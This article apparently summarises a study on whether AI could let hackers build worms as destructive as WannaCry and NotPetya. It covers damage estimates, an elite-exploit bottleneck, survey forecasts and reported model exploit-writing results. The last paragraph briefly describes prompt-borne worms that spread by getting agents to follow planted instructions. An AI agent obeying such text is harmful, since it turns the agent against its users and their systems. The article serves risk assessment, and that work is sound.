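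The worms could have done much more harm if WannaCry had lacked its check or NotPetya had spread between companies. Halstead and Righetti first assumed that WannaCry kept doubling every 1.2 hours. After 13 more hours it would have infected 444 million machines, more than the roughly 400 million that could have been vulnerable, at a cost of $3.9 trillion. They reject this figure because growth would have slowed once a third to a half of the machines were infected, and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers fail. The constant doubling time doesn't fit the first seven hours either. Counting back from the 230,000 machines infected by then gives about 4,000 at the start, so the worm must have begun on thousands of machines or spread faster at first. Their final estimate for a worst case in 2017 is about $100 billion, close to the lower end of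 the scenarios published by Lloyd's, the insurance market.

### The exploit bottleneck and the forecasts

Judging by the past, many people would release a destructive worm if they could. Halstead and Righetti list 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023. Thirteen of them appeared by 2004, and many of those were apparently written by individuals with modest skills. Partly in response to these attacks, Microsoft began filtering email and releasing fixes on a regular schedule from 2003, about four years after Melissa, the first worm on the list. The only worms on the list after 2008 are WannaCry and NotPetya.

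Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle is an "elite exploit", a tool that breaks into a machine without any action by its user, runs the attacker's code with at least an administrator's powers, and works on over 10 million systems. The NSA reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw behind EternalBlue and writing the tool, while a program for encrypting or wiping files now sells for about $1,000. Two states used such exploits within three months of their leak.

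Two worms are not much evidence, and the study offers another explanation for them. Russia and perhaps North Korea might have had comparable exploits but saved them for spying, and used EternalBlue instead because everyone would soon have the fix. Even under that explanation, good exploits would be scarce enough for states to hoard them.

To find out how much AI could change this, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong contest records. They asked what would happen if a freely downloadable model without safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers develop an elite exploit in three months. In that case, the median expert estimated a 41% chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage during 2026, about three and a half times the estimate without such a model. The median forecaster's estimate tripled to 15%.

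These medians come from only 21 people in the first round, in July and August 2025, and 17 in the second, which included only four experts. Halstead and Righetti chose the experts partly because they were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the study. Experts and forecasters also disagreed widely on basic questions. The median expert gave a team of ten experienced hackers a 1% chance of developing an elite exploit in a year, while the median forecaster gave them 25%. Halstead and Righetti report that their own estimates broadly agree with the survey on the overall size of the risk, but they had adjusted some of those estimates towards the survey's answers, so the agreement is not independent support.

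The dates are the most outdated part of the survey. The median forecaster expected models to reach the level in the question in 2029, and the median expert in 2031. All of them answered before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. An earlier Anthropic model had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative. When they finished the study, they did not think models had reached the level in the question. Nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, and none of its known exploits met every part of their definition. One exploit could take full control of a machine without any action by its user, but it worked on FreeBSD, an operating system with too few users to qualify.

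The study deliberately excludes worms that use AI to change their own code after release. It covers people who use AI to write another WannaCry, which is only part of the danger from self-propagating agent software. The exploit bottleneck may not protect against the rest. A prompt-borne worm needs an agent that follows its instructions, and an adaptive worm can use many ordinary flaws and stolen passwords instead of one exploit that works on 10 million machines.
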